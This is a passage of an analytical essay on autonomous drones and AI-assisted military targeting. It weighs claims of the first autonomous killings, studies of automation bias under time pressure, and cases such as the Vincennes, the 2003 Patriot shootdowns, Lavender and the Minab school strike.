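Bondar carefully described the attack as the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system caused civilian deaths. Other outlets described it more broadly. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, called the deaths the first that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, a claim that would cover soldiers as well as civilians. The subheading of CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) mentioned neither civilians nor Russia and called it the first fatal case involving AI-operated equipment, although the article itself says "one of the first".

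The broadest claim to be first is wrong if landmines count as autonomous weapons. If the claim is limited to drones that recognise their targets, there are at least two earlier contenders.

The better-known case comes from Libya, where forces loyal to the UN-recognised government drove back those of General Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted retreating troops and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack drone. The panel said the autonomous systems could attack without a data link to an operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

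The panel did not report a killing by an autonomous drone, although many people read this as the first. It described how the weapons had been programmed without saying whether any particular attack had been autonomous. The phrase "significant casualties", in the next paragraph of its report, refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. The legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu, in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), also found no definite statement that an unsupervised system had killed anyone.

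The Libya case is only a possible precedent. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher whose article helped make it famous, wrote that it would be a historic first "if anyone was killed", as WRVO (2021) reported. He said in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) that the drone could attack people autonomously but that nobody knew whether it had. Its maker, STM, disputed that it had this capability, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

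In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that ten autonomous quadcopters had attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024. Two soldiers died, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). The drones were set to destroy whatever they found in an area, in what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator Mode". AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that he said the drones sent back no video and his company had not repeated the trial.

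If he is right, autonomous drones killed soldiers two years before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. The software he describes could also attack anything in an area, not just certain objects at one address. But the claim comes from a drone maker, and Kyiv has not confirmed it, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes. Ukraine's rules forbid autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, but its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that the armed forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza knew of no deaths from those tests.

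Small Wars Journal also notes that a drone without a data link may leave no video or operator's log. Zaporizhzhia became the best-documented case partly because several drones failed to explode and their computers were not encrypted. A more careful manufacturer could leave future investigators without most of that evidence.

### Interceptors and swarms

Ukraine also uses drones to ram or blow up other drones, which is far cheaper than firing a Patriot missile at each one. The defenders have more time to act than a ship's crew does. A Shahed flies at about 185 kilometres an hour, so defenders who detect one 20 kilometres away have around six and a half minutes, which is easily enough for a person to approve an interception.

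Steering the interceptor into its target is harder. If it flies head-on at 300 kilometres an hour, the two drones close the last 100 metres in three-quarters of a second, which leaves a pilot almost no chance to correct an error, especially if the video lags. Speed is a good reason to automate this last manoeuvre, but not the decision to intercept.

Large attacks can leave an operator much less time for each decision. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that needs a person only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal. If 64 Shaheds arrived together and one operator had to approve each interception within those six and a half minutes, each decision would get about six seconds. Eight operators would have nearly 50 seconds for each. The time pressure in this case comes from the number of incoming drones, and a commander can reduce it by adding operators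 or detecting the attack earlier.

A swarm, in the strict sense, is a group of drones that coordinate with each other, for example by sharing what they detect and dividing up targets. This lets one operator direct many drones by setting the task and the area. Firstpost's *Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how to attack Russian military*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, describes three Ukrainian drones that flew towards a Russian position at night and set the timing of their strike by coordinating with each other.

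Writers often use "swarm" more loosely. The Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia flew together, but if none of them was transmitting, they could not have been coordinating by radio. Kokhanovskyy's ten quadcopters may also have been hunting separately, since he said there was "no connection to the drone at all". The combat reports from Ukraine so far describe handfuls of drones, not the hundreds of cooperating machines that the word suggests.

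The immediate reason to build drone swarms is a shortage of pilots and radio capacity, though swarms may eventually move too fast for an operator to follow. Leys warns that a fleet of unmanned vehicles all reporting to their operators could overwhelm both the operators and the communications links. Letting the drones settle routine matters among themselves reduces that traffic without requiring them to choose what to attack.

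### When speed is the real reason for autonomy

A weapon needs autonomy for speed when a trained person with a good view of the situation and a working link would still be too slow. The Phalanx clearly meets this condition, since its targets may be in range for less than two seconds. A Patriot battery may also meet it when facing several ballistic missiles at once, but usually doesn't when the only object on the radar is an aircraft several minutes away.

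Other weapons operate autonomously for reasons that have little to do with speed. The American CAPTOR, which Leys describes, is a torpedo that waits underwater until it recognises the sound of an enemy vessel. It may wait a long time, and its owners cannot easily send it signals through the water.

| Weapon and target | Time available for a decision | Main reason for autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx against a missile | A few seconds at most | Speed |
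| Patriot against a ballistic missile | About a minute or less | Speed |
| Small drone against a truck the pilot has marked | As long as the pilot can watch it | Jamming |
| Molniya against a petrol station | As long as the planners want | Working without a pilot or radio link |
| CAPTOR against a passing vessel | Possibly weeks of waiting | Poor communication underwater |

The Molniya has no control signal to jam and no pilot for the enemy to hunt. Kramer adds that such a drone can hit more accurately than one that only flies to coordinates. These serious military advantages explain why McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will end human targeting altogether.

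Armies whose drones face jamming also have more alternatives than a missile defence has. A fibre-optic cable can preserve a pilot's control, although it limits the drone's range and can snag or break. With final guidance, a person can choose the target before the link fails, and the drone then steers itself to it. Where neither works, an army that insists on human selection gives up a real capability, but it doesn't lose a ship because someone hesitated. The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was a fixed target, so the people who sent the drone could have studied it for weeks.

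## What short review times do to human judgement

An officer reviewing a proposed target has to answer a few factual questions, such as whether the truck in the picture is really a rocket launcher, how old the picture is and who else is nearby. In a short review, the officer can check only some of the answers and has to accept the rest from software or colleagues.

### Speed and accuracy

People usually gather evidence until they think they have enough to decide. If they have to answer sooner, they rely on less evidence and make more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off.

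In an invented example, each check an officer makes on the truck points to the right answer 70 percent of the time, and the officer goes with the majority. The officer is right 70 percent of the time after one check, 84 percent after five, and 92 percent after eleven. Cutting eleven checks to five lowers accuracy by eight percentage points, while cutting five to one lowers it by fourteen. A commander can therefore shorten a long review with fairly little loss of accuracy, but shortening an already short one does more damage.

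These figures hold only if the checks are independent. If all eleven rely on the same outdated database entry, they are no more useful than one check, and extra time helps only if the officer uses it to consult a different source.

Time pressure can also make people rely more on how a screen presents the evidence. Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who studies automation, writes in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004) that people often solve messy problems well under stress by drawing on experience, but that experience and presentation can also mislead them. For example, they may look for information that confirms what they already believe. An officer who first sees the truck labelled "launcher" may look for launch tubes and overlook the hook of a crane.

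### How many errors get through

A simple formula shows why the quality of review matters so much when software proposes many targets:

wrong strikes = nominations × error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 10 percent of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of those 100 errors let 20 wrong strikes through. If they are rushed and catch only 20 percent, they let 80 through. The table adds two other cases. All its inputs are invented.

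| Nominations | Error rate | Errors caught | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 80% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 80% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 80 |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 20% | 20 |

A headquarters that handles ten times as many targets makes ten times as many wrong strikes, even if its reviewers are just as careful. Better software can compensate for worse review, as the last row shows. An officer who praises the software's accuracy and a critic who says nobody checks it could both be right.

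A second reviewer helps less when the two reviews are not independent. If two people each independently catch half of 100 mistaken targets, together they catch 75 and leave 25 wrong strikes. But if the second person relaxes because the first has already approved the target, or if both look at the same misleading picture, the number of wrong strikes will be closer to 50.

The formula also treats every strike on a correctly identified target as a success. Shereshevsky (2026), a legal scholar at the University of Haifa, questions this in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, pointing out that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them. Armed forces often hold back, sometimes only because they lack the capacity to strike everything. If software finds 50 lawful targets a day where a staff used to find 100 a year, that practical limit largely disappears.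 His argument is theoretical rather than empirical.

### Why reviewers miss a machine's mistakes

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, perhaps by approving a strike on a crane that the software has labelled a launcher. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the software raised no alarm, and may overlook an ambulance that the software hasn't marked.

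The usual explanation for people's bias towards accepting a system's answer is that this takes less effort than working one out. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues describe a less obvious motive, "moral buffering", in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. Someone who defers to a system can share the blame if things go wrong, so deferring may feel safer even when there is plenty of time to think.

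People watching for rare events also tend to miss more of them over time, and software errors become rarer as the software gets more accurate. An officer who reviews 80 nominations an hour will meet an error every seven and a half minutes on average if the software is wrong 10 percent of the time, and every 75 minutes if it is wrong 1 percent of the time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people with consistently accurate aids made more automation-bias errors than people whose aids varied in accuracy.

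More accurate software can still reduce the number of wrong strikes, even if reviewers stop checking its nominations. If 1 percent of 1,000 nominations are wrong and reviewers check none of them, 10 wrong strikes get through, compared with the 20 that careful reviewers let through when 10 percent were wrong. The danger is that the software may suddenly become less accurate, for instance because the weather changes or the enemy starts using decoys, after reviewers have lost the habit of checking.

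### Options that never reach the reviewer

*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes workflows in which software determines which options a commander sees, so even a careful reviewer can have little to decide. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander sees several possible targets but gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, the commander sees only the recommended target.

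Suppose software detects two launchers, one beside a farmhouse and the other in an empty field. It ranks the first higher because its image is clearer, and shows the officer only that one. The officer might spend ten minutes reviewing it, correctly confirm that it is a launcher and approve the strike, without learning that a strike on the other would have endangered nobody. Under the formula for wrong strikes, this would still count as a success.

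Filtering can remove evidence in the same way. If the software leaves out yesterday's blurred photograph of workmen using the "launcher" to lift steel, a longer look at today's picture may not help. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that ranking and filtering constrain people's judgement, while a fast tempo gives them less time to reflect. The reviewer can find what was left out only by searching the original material, which is the work the software was meant to save.

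In a training exercise described by Talbert, software monitoring a hotel's cameras lost track of a role-player who left by a side exit with his head lowered and a simple disguise. The software gave that camera's video a low priority and ranked more confident matches from elsewhere above it. After another sensor suggested that the man had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven walk. The analyst could correct the mistake because the footage was still available and there was time to watch it.

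The argument is plausible, but neither Talbert nor Annett and Giordano measure how often the software drops good options. Staffs without such software also leave things out, as General Votel's did because it lacked analysts. A fair test would compare what the software drops with what an overworked staff drops.

A first proposal can narrow people's thinking even when they are free to consider others. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. Early in the game, one team asked Donovan, a system running the language model GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players took about 30 minutes to notice. Even then, one of them defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." This evidence, which Wilcox and Metcalf call anecdotal, suggests that half an hour of review may not be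 enough if people begin with the machine's answer.

### Experiments on time pressure and deference

Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues hypothesised that people under time pressure lean more on automation to cope with the extra work. To test this, they designed an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. Participants used an automated aid to match missiles to missions, and the experimenters changed the time requirements towards the end. Cummings, who was part of that team, had also tested a simple decision aid for the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile, and found a potential for automation bias. The analysis behind that test identified tasks that designers should not automate.

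Larger experiments have mostly combined time pressure with other difficulties. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a randomly right or wrong recommendation, attributed to an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

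They switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. With an AI adviser, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a little more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

Participants also switched more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds came last and had more heavily obscured images as well as a time limit three seconds shorter, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from the lost time. Participants also had good reason to listen to an adviser who might know more, because they did barely better than chance even without a time limit. In five untimed practice rounds, they got an average of 2.65 right, when guessing would have produced 2.5.

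Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much stronger deference in simulated drone strikes. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked as an enemy or a civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall how it had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer, and had to decide whether to fire a missile. The experimenters had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had said it could be wrong.

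The robot's advice was random. When it disagreed with participants, they reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time in the first experiment, with 135 people, and 67.3 percent of the time in the second, with 423 people online. Their initial answers had been right in 72.1 percent of trials in the first experiment and 65.0 percent in the second. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8 percent in the first and 41.3 percent in the second, which is worse than guessing.

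Uncertainty is a better explanation than a deadline for why participants gave in, because they saw the images only briefly but could take as long as they liked to answer. In the first experiment, those who reversed their answer had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who stood by it. A short review might therefore make an officer more likely to defer by leaving them less sure of what the picture shows. This inference is reasonable, but Holbrook and colleagues did not test it.

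### Results from military participants

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of ordinary adults by arguing that identifying aircraft is a task for fairly junior personnel, who have no obvious reason to perform differently. Their later work with Samotin casts doubt on this. The three researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

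The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, and the civilians 52 percent. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets also paid more attention to whether the researchers had described an adviser as thoroughly tested.

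Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but they can't prove it, because the cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, and knew more about AI. Both groups also failed to switch to correct advice in about 45 percent of the rounds. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. The figure probably overstates their distrust, because the totals suggest that it includes rounds in which the participant's first answer was already right and the AI agreed.

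The study closest to actual targeting found aversion to software instead of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a replica of a military targeting aid in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if they expected heavy collateral damage. This gap disappeared when the information was more detailed.

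This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer a machine's advice to a person's, but weaker evidence about how many errors they would catch. Someone can trust software less than a colleague and still approve most of its mistakes. Participants in an experiment also know that researchers are watching them, and they haven't spent a night shift reviewing dozens of targets. Shereshevsky himself warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

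In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed Australian officer cadets, 54 in one round and 27 in another, video clips of a person approaching friendly troops, perhaps with a rifle or a camera, and had them decide whether to shoot. Some clips carried correct labels of the kind that recognition software produces, some carried wrong ones, and some had none. Neither correct nor wrong labels made a significant difference in these simple scenes, where the cadets trusted what they saw. With so few participants, the researchers could have missed a small effect.

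People sometimes defer to advice whether it comes from a machine or a human. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work with a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets then faced a dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 48 percent changed their answer, with almost the same proportion for both kinds of adviser. Nearly all of those cadets changed their answer again when they received the opposite advice. The study had no group that answered twice without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway.

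| Study | Participants | What the experimenters varied |
|---|---|---|
| Boussemart and colleagues | People planning simulated strikes | Time requirements |
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 adults | Type and accuracy of adviser; time limit together with image quality |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | The same |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 people from a university and online | Robot's appearance and whether it agreed |
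| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Source of the information, expected harm, amount of detail |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 officer cadets | Correct, wrong or missing labels |
| Tossell and colleagues | 62 cadets | Robot or human adviser |

Only the first of these experiments was mainly about time. The others show that people sometimes defer to bad advice, but not how much more often an officer would do so with 45 seconds instead of two minutes. Experiments with lay participants can show that a bias exists and what triggers it, but the participants' error rates are a poor guide to those of a trained targeting cell. Even cadets have little of a serving officer's experience.

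The aircraft and drone experiments also differ from real targeting because participants formed their own opinion before they received the machine's output, whereas an officer using Maven often sees the software's label first. Officers in the field could therefore defer to the software more than participants did in the laboratory.

### When deference helps, and how to reduce it

People make many mistakes on their own. Holbrook's participants were wrong in 28 and 35 percent of trials before the robot gave any advice. In the *Vincennes* disaster, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's system correctly identified the airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

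A fair comparison is between a hurried person with software and the same hurried person without it. Suppose an officer with ten seconds to decide is right 70 percent of the time and the software is right 90 percent of the time. If the officer accepts every recommendation, accuracy rises by 20 percentage points. But the officer's judgement then adds nothing, and no one catches the remaining errors. Ideally, the officer would accept most recommendations and reject the few that are wrong, which requires knowing what kinds of mistake the software makes.

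Training can help reduce automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends combining it with design and organisational processes. Practice with a faulty aid can make the bias worse if nobody points out the aid's faults. In one of the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased system kept making its errors after the experimenters took it away.

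Explanations can also help or harm judgement. The Israeli participants were less averse to the software when it showed more of its evidence, which helps if its recommendation is right. But Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that explanations that are too simple or demand too much thought can increase misplaced trust.

Talbert proposes changing the routine so that analysts record a judgement before seeing how confident the software is, and the person who finds a target is not the one who approves it. Challenging a recommendation should take no more clicks than accepting it, and whoever authorises a strike should give a one-sentence reason. To avoid the triage trap, military doctrine would also have to specify when software must show alternative targets or competing explanations.

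Some of these measures may be less effective than they seem. Holbrook's participants recorded their own judgement first and still reversed it most of the time when the robot disagreed. The measures also use some of the time the software saves. If each one-sentence reason took ten seconds, 1,000 nominations would take nearly three hours of work. Talbert accepts that delay for deliberate strikes but not for missile defence.

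## Cases in which people had seconds or minutes to judge

Accidents and mistaken strikes show how trained people behave when a wrong decision could kill someone, whereas participants in an experiment know that nobody will die. However, investigators have to reconstruct what the people involved saw and thought from logs and interviews.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Airbus was bound for Dubai with 290 people on board and had left 27 minutes late. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, could compare the crew's recollections with data from the ship's Aegis computers.

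| Time after take-off | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| First minutes | A climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code | An operator reported a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |
| About 3 minutes | The aircraft was still climbing | The captain, Will Rogers, heard that a possible F-14 was approaching |
| 4 to 6 minutes | The climb continued | The aircraft was ignoring radio warnings, and then it was descending |
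| About 7 minutes | The aircraft was at roughly 12,000 feet and climbing | It was below 8,000 feet and diving towards the ship |

Rogers then fired two missiles, which destroyed the airliner and killed everyone on board. He had decided about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of the threat, while also directing a gun battle from a ship that was turning hard.

Fogarty's team concluded that the military code had probably come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left his equipment pointed at the airport. After he reported the code, the men around him expected an attack and interpreted later data to fit that expectation, which the investigators called "scenario fulfillment". Someone called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. The crew had also sent several of its warnings on a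 military frequency that the airliner could not receive.

The error was human, but the equipment made it easier. The ship's large displays showed an aircraft's position but not its altitude, so an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small screen to tell whether it was climbing. Those numbers were correct, but the system did not interpret them or label the contact as an airliner. Aegis had also given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant aircraft that was descending. Some later analysts suspect that this misled the crew, because anyone who typed in the old number would have seen the other plane's altitude. Fogarty's team did not reach that conclusion.

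David Carlson, who commanded the frigate *Sides* nearby, had roughly the same few minutes and judged that the aircraft was no threat. Although his ship was not in the gun battle and nobody thought the aircraft was diving at him, the comparison suggests that lack of time alone did not cause the mistake.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The crew of the *Vincennes* overlooked correct data, whereas the Patriot crews in the Iraq War believed a computer that was wrong.

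In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software wrongly classified the aircraft, based on its flight path, as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading for the battery. The soldiers operating the battery sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had failed without its crew noticing. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the soldiers could not easily get information from other units. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

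The British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria were too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might use. Instructors had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

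On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, interference between radars had produced a false track, which the software reported as a ballistic missile. An officer at the battalion's headquarters ordered the battery to make its launchers ready, but did not order it to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so the computer launched two interceptors as soon as the launchers were ready, and they homed in on White's aircraft. People could have prevented the launch, but they misunderstood what the order to ready the launchers would do.

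The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance and published its summary in 2005. The board called the missile defence a substantial success because the batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas. It blamed the accidents on poor electronic identification, weak links between units and largely automatic operation. It wanted operators to be more involved, which would require new software, new displays and different training.

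Its figures also show why a fairly reliable classifier could be dangerous. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, and there were only those nine missiles. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms and nine real ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong, and a crew that trusted them all would have shot down friendly aircraft as well as the missiles. Several batteries might also observe the same flight, which creates more chances for error.

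Major General Michael Vane of the US Army described a Patriot crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by 1 minute of panic". More time to decide in that last minute would help only if the operators had practised questioning what the screen showed them.

### Lavender in Gaza

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly picked out suspected militants, comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published in April 2024 by +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the software scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

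After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, intelligence staff checked by hand a sample of several hundred names marked by the Lavender software and judged about 90 percent of them correct, the officers said. Roughly two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. At one point the software had marked 37,000 people, mostly suspected junior militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day, as Vision of Humanity recounts. He used the time to check that the target was a man, because the militant groups did not recruit women, and felt he had no value "apart from being a stamp of approval". Other software then alerted the army when a marked man entered his home, where his family might be.

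The Israeli military disputes this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. It says analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal requirements.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because they have neither the software nor its logs. The testimony is detailed and comes from several people, but all of them are anonymous and spoke to the same journalist. In a 2023 lecture, an Israeli intelligence officer described a machine-learning tool that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants. The lecture makes it more likely that such software existed and casts some doubt on the denial, but it doesn't show how long officers spent on each name in Gaza. "Database" could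 also accurately describe a system that stores scores, so the more important disagreement is over what analysts did with the output.

Readers often multiply the two best-known figures to estimate that the army wrongly marked 3,700 people. This estimate assumes that the sample was representative and that the error rate stayed the same as the list grew. It counts people marked, not people killed.

If the officers' account is right, they could have caught few of the software's errors in a 20-second check. They would have noticed a woman on the list, but not a policeman whose contacts resembled a militant's or a man using a militant's old phone. To find those errors, they would have needed to read the intelligence behind the score.

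The officers could probably have had time to check each name more carefully. Ten minutes for each of 37,000 names comes to about 6,200 hours, or twelve days for 50 officers working ten hours a day. A man's location can change from minute to minute, but his membership in Hamas rarely does, so an army could check his identity slowly and still act quickly when it found him. The reported reviews were short because commanders wanted many targets soon, not because they faced an incoming missile.

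### The school in Minab

The Iran war's most closely examined mistake is the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media put the toll at 168. The school is on the same block as buildings that the Revolutionary Guard's navy used, and Just Security describes those buildings as lawful targets.

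The error began long before the war. Satellite pictures from 2013 show the school and the base as one compound, but by 2016 there was a fence between them and the school had a separate entrance. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an American analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but investigators found that nobody saw the note because the military's systems were not connected, and the building stayed on the list as a naval facility.

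Central Command compiles target lists over many years, and military lawyers examine them. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that people would normally have looked at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. Nobody has said publicly whether they did.

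Three sources told CNN that before the strike on a school in Minab, the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts to verify the outdated intelligence again, but senior commanders bypassed them. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but its findings never reached the targeting database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

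The evidence that the missile was American is strong. Several news organisations independently concluded this, and officials told The New York Times (2026) that a preliminary military inquiry had agreed. The officials also said that officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The claim that alerts were ignored is less well established because it comes from anonymous sources. The Pentagon had not released its findings as of 26 November 2026, although an official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit.

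In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report* on the anti-war site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's view that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". Anzalone writes that the United States intentionally targeted a school building, but the mission's wording is narrower and refers to recklessness about what the building was. The Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the US State Department dismissed the findings. The mission also blamed the United States for a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people, but Central Command denies carrying it out, and the public findings do not connect it to targeting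 software.

AI's role in Minab is unproven. O'Connor mentions media reports of over-reliance on it, while Albergotti's sources blame the people who built the target list and say the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. No published inquiry has shown that Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target. It is plausible that Maven contributed indirectly, though nobody has documented this. If software lets a headquarters strike 1,000 targets in a day, staff have 1,000 old entries to verify, and commanders who can strike them all may be reluctant to wait for the checks.

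The building was on the list before the war, so nobody had to judge it in seconds. If verifying each entry took an analyst an hour, 50 analysts could have checked 1,000 entries in two ten-hour days. The United States and Israel chose when to attack, so they could have taken those two days or postponed strikes on unverified buildings.

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, since it can compare images and search public sources quickly. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. The reported surveillance tool supports his point about detection, but detecting a change helps only if someone has to act on it. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that false assumptions often go unchallenged, and that AI that only copies existing tasks "can speed up that type of error".

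### A firefight in Afghanistan

Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost in August 2009. Twenty hours into a battle, intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Every source agreed, so he authorised them to fire. They shot at the wrong place and wounded two fellow Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos writes that he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

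He concludes that people should keep the decision to kill in close ground combat. He argues that soldiers there have to infer what someone intends, whereas software only compares sensor data with learned patterns. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the air or on the open sea, and that software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009.

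A trained person misjudged the scene in Ramos's own case, so it doesn't prove that people judge such scenes better than machines would. It does show that sources can agree and still be wrong, perhaps because the snipers and gunners already expected to see the enemy where the radio messages had placed him. A commander who makes the decision can also answer for it afterwards, which matters to Ramos even when the decision is bad. To compare human and machine error rates, researchers would need data on many similar firefights, including unreported ones in which a leader's judgement prevented a shooting.

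### What would have prevented the errors

| Case | Would more time have helped? | What else might have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes* | Possibly, but waiting seemed dangerous | A display that showed the aircraft climbing |
| Tornado | Probably, according to the British board | Narrower criteria for missiles, working identification equipment |
| F/A-18 | Possibly, if firing had required a separate order | Shared radar data to expose the false track |
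| Lavender, as the officers described it | Only if they had used it to read the intelligence | More accurate scores |
| Minab | Yes, if analysts had used it to verify the entry | Connected databases, a block on outdated targets |
| Ramos's platoon | Only if it had brought new information | Software that flagged contradictions |

The Tornado is the clearest case for delay, because an official inquiry found that even a short wait would probably have prevented the shootdown. But waiting was risky, because the Patriot crew might have died if the symbol on the screen had been a real anti-radiation missile. Rogers faced the same problem with an aircraft covering more than six nautical miles a minute. For people in their position, a clearer display or a working link to another unit helps more than advice to take longer, because it lets them learn more in the time they have.

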